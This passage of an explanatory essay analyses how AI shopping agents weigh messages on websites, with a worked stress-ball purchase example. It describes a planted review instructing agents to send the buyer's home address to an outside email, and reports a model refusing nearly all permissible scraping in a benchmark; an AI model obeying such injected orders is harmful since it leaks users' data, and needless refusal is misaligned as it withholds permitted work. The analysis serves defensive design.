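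Supporters' argument is strongest where punishment afterward doesn't work. If a site can trace only one agent in ten, an agent's user has little to fear from a lawsuit, but an agent that refuses doesn't have to be traced. Supporters could extend the idea to recognized norms such as robots.txt, which rest on custom rather than law.

Opponents can reply that laws differ between countries, some are unjust, and lawyers often disagree about what they require. An agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be of little use. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to doing this in *ScrapeBench*, where it refused to scrape nearly all the sites that had no rule against scraping.

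The principles "serve the user within the law" and "follow the law" differ when it is unclear whether an action is legal. Under the first, the law is a limit on what the agent does for the user, and the user gets the benefit of the doubt. Under the second, obeying the law is one of the agent's own aims, so the agent should try to find out whether the action is legal before taking it.

### Five kinds of message

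Much of the disagreement is about only some of a website's content. A page can contain factual claims, permission or refusal to use the site, prices, attempts to persuade, or orders that serve someone else's ends. An agent can ask the four questions below about each message. They are a synthesis, not a published standard.

| Message | Is it authentic? | Is it within the sender's authority? | Is it lawful? | Does it matter to the user? |
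|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | Did the shop write it, or a reviewer? | Posting a claim can't make it true, but a shop should know its own stock | Not if it misleads buyers | Yes, if it could change her choice |
| Permission | Is it in the shop's own terms or rules file? | Yes, for the shop's pages and checkout, but not for what the agent does elsewhere | Usually, though competition or disability law may limit it | Yes, if it stops the purchase or puts her account at risk |
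| Price | Does it come from the shop's payment system? | The shop can set it, but only the user can agree to pay it | Usually, unless the shop hides it until the end | Yes, if it changes the best choice or exceeds her budget |
| Persuasion | Did the named reviewer really say it? | It needs no authority, because it only asks for attention | Yes, unless it is deceptive | Only if it reflects something she cares about |
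| Order that serves someone else's ends | Often not, but a dishonest owner may have written it | No, because the user's data and money aren't the sender's | Often not | Yes, because it could harm her |

An agent should not follow an instruction just because it is authentic. If a shop's owner really wrote an instruction to send customers' card numbers to a third party, the agent should still refuse it.

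An agent should classify a website's message by what the message would make it do, regardless of the message's form. Suppose a shop's rules file says that agents must describe the shop's ball as the best one available. The agent should treat this as advertising, even though it looks like a permission rule, because the shop has no authority over what the agent tells its user.

Ranking instructions by who gave them helps an agent most with orders and least with claims and persuasion. A dishonest seller can get an agent to buy a bad product by making a false claim about it, without giving any order. In experiments by Robinson and colleagues, bad advice lowered agents' success at choosing among online listings by an average of 46 percentage points, even though the agents knew it was only a suggestion. An agent therefore needs to check what it reads as well as know whom to obey.

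### One shopping trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a stress ball the size of a softball for at most $15, delivered. It finds one for $13 at a stationery shop, where it also finds these five messages:

- The terms say "no automated purchases".
- Agents have to pay 50 cents to search the catalog.
- The label on the $13 ball says "best seller".
- A warning says that only two are left, although the shop has 400.
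- A customer review tells agents to send the buyer's home address to an outside email account.

The three views lead to these decisions:

| Message | Serve the user within the law | Defer to the site owner | Follow law and recognized norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated purchases | Buy, if this is legal and the risk to her account is small | Don't buy | Don't buy if she has agreed to the terms |
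| Fee for agents | Pay, leave, or browse as an ordinary visitor if this is legal | Pay or leave | Pay or leave |
| "Best seller" | Treat as weak evidence | Treat as weak evidence | Treat as weak evidence |
| False stock warning | Check it, and don't hurry | Check it, and don't hurry | Check it, and don't hurry |
| Send the address elsewhere | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

They agree on the last three rows. An agent can defer to an owner about her property without believing everything she says about her stock, let alone obeying a stranger who has posted a review on her site. Developers can therefore train agents to resist hostile orders and doubt sales talk without first deciding how much respect a site's rules deserve.

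An agent can't just have a list of secrets, because it has to give the address to the shop for delivery but withhold it from the reviewer. KIberblick reports that the 2026 Model Spec covers this with a principle called "contextual integrity", under which information that belongs in one setting may not belong in another.

The agent can't see the shop's shelves, so it needs a way to judge the stock warning. Suppose one product in ten is about to sell out, and the shop always puts a warning on those. If it also puts one on 5% of its other products, a product with a warning has a 69% chance of being about to sell out. If it puts one on 80% of the others, the chance is only 12%, hardly more than the 10% the agent would have assumed without a warning. The agent can find out which kind of shop it is in by opening other product pages. About 15% of all products would carry a warning in the more honest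 shop, compared with 82% in the other.

The three views differ on the fee only if the agent might avoid it. With the fee, the ball costs $13.50, so paying makes sense if the next cheapest shop charges $13.80. But people can search the shop's pages for free, and so could an agent that looked like an ordinary browser. A defender of user access might see this as the customer reading a public page with her own software. Someone who defers to owners would call it taking a service without paying. A law-following agent should be wary of disguising itself to avoid the fee, since that could be fraud.

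The ban on automated purchases is the hardest message to deal with. *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that an agent in the user's own browser may not break federal anti-hacking law by ignoring such a ban, but the user may still be breaking a contract. It isn't clear that breaking a contract counts as breaking the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. On his view, a law-following agent could buy the ball and leave its user to pay for any harm. Many other lawyers think a promise creates an obligation to keep it, and an agent built on their view wouldn't buy the ball.

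The agent can also avoid the problem by choosing the ball, filling in the order form and letting the user press the button herself. She gets nearly all the benefit of the agent, and a person makes the purchase, as the shop wanted. This wouldn't satisfy a shop that objects to agents browsing at all, or help a user who has asked for monthly orders while she is away.

Having a second agent press the button wouldn't be a solution. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec states that models shouldn't get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This principle would be sensible for a website's restrictions too, whether or not OpenAI had those in mind.

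### When to tell the user

An agent that asked the user about every notice would overwhelm her. If it compared 40 shops for a stress ball and found three notices at each, it would ask 120 questions. She would soon start agreeing without reading, so her approval would no longer protect anyone.

An agent can decide whether to ask the user by comparing the burden of interrupting her with the loss that asking might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that she would choose differently if asked, *L* what she would lose if the agent didn't ask, and *c* the burden of the interruption. The agent should ask when *pL* is greater than *c*.

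Suppose an interruption takes time worth 50 cents to her. If there is a 10% chance that she would object to the 50-cent fee, asking would save her only 5 cents on average, so the agent should pay the fee and mention it afterward. For the ban, suppose there is a 20% chance that she would choose to stop, and a 5% chance that ignoring the ban would lose her an account worth $200 to her. The expected loss is $10, so *pL* is $2. That is more than the 50 cents of her time, so the agent should ask.

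However, the agent has to estimate *p*, and its estimate may be wrong. OpenAI doesn't want its models to treat a prediction of what a user would decide as a decision she has already made. For large or irreversible steps, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate. KIberblick describes an example from the Model Spec in which an agent normally pays bills by itself but asks first when a supplier's bank details have changed. The change may be innocent, but the money could be hard to recover.

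Users can also answer some questions in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users set rules for what the agents may do alone, and a separate check that runs before the agents act. Our shopper could allow fees up to a dollar and require her approval for any purchase that a shop's terms forbid. The agent would then need to ask her only about those purchases and any cases her rules don't cover.

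The agent should tell its user about the hostile review even though she doesn't have to decide anything about it. She may have other software that reads the same page, and she may want to shop somewhere else. The shop's owner would probably like to know too, since the review is on the shop's site.

### What formats and signatures could settle

Standard formats can show an agent what kind of message it is reading. An agent that finds "no automated purchases" in a permission manifest doesn't have to guess whether the phrase is a rule or a remark. If ordinary code applies the rule, the model doesn't have to read any text from the site, which leaves less room for prompt injection.

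A file at a fixed location also helps with authenticity. The encryption that protects most websites shows that a page came from the shop's server, but not who wrote each sentence on it. A reviewer can add text to a product page but normally can't edit the shop's manifest. If someone breaks into the server, though, the manifest is no more reliable than the rest of the site.

Signed requests let the shop identify whose agent is visiting, but they don't help the agent decide whether to believe the shop. For that, the agent would need the information it receives to be signed too, such as a review site's signed confirmation that it recommended the ball.

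No format can show that a stock warning is true or that a shop is entitled to ban a price comparison. An operator that wants to cooperate could start by giving its agent a standing instruction to obey a manifest's rules about the site's own buttons and forms, and to treat everything else on the site as information. Under OpenAI's ranking, this would give those rules the operator's authority without giving any to the reviewer.
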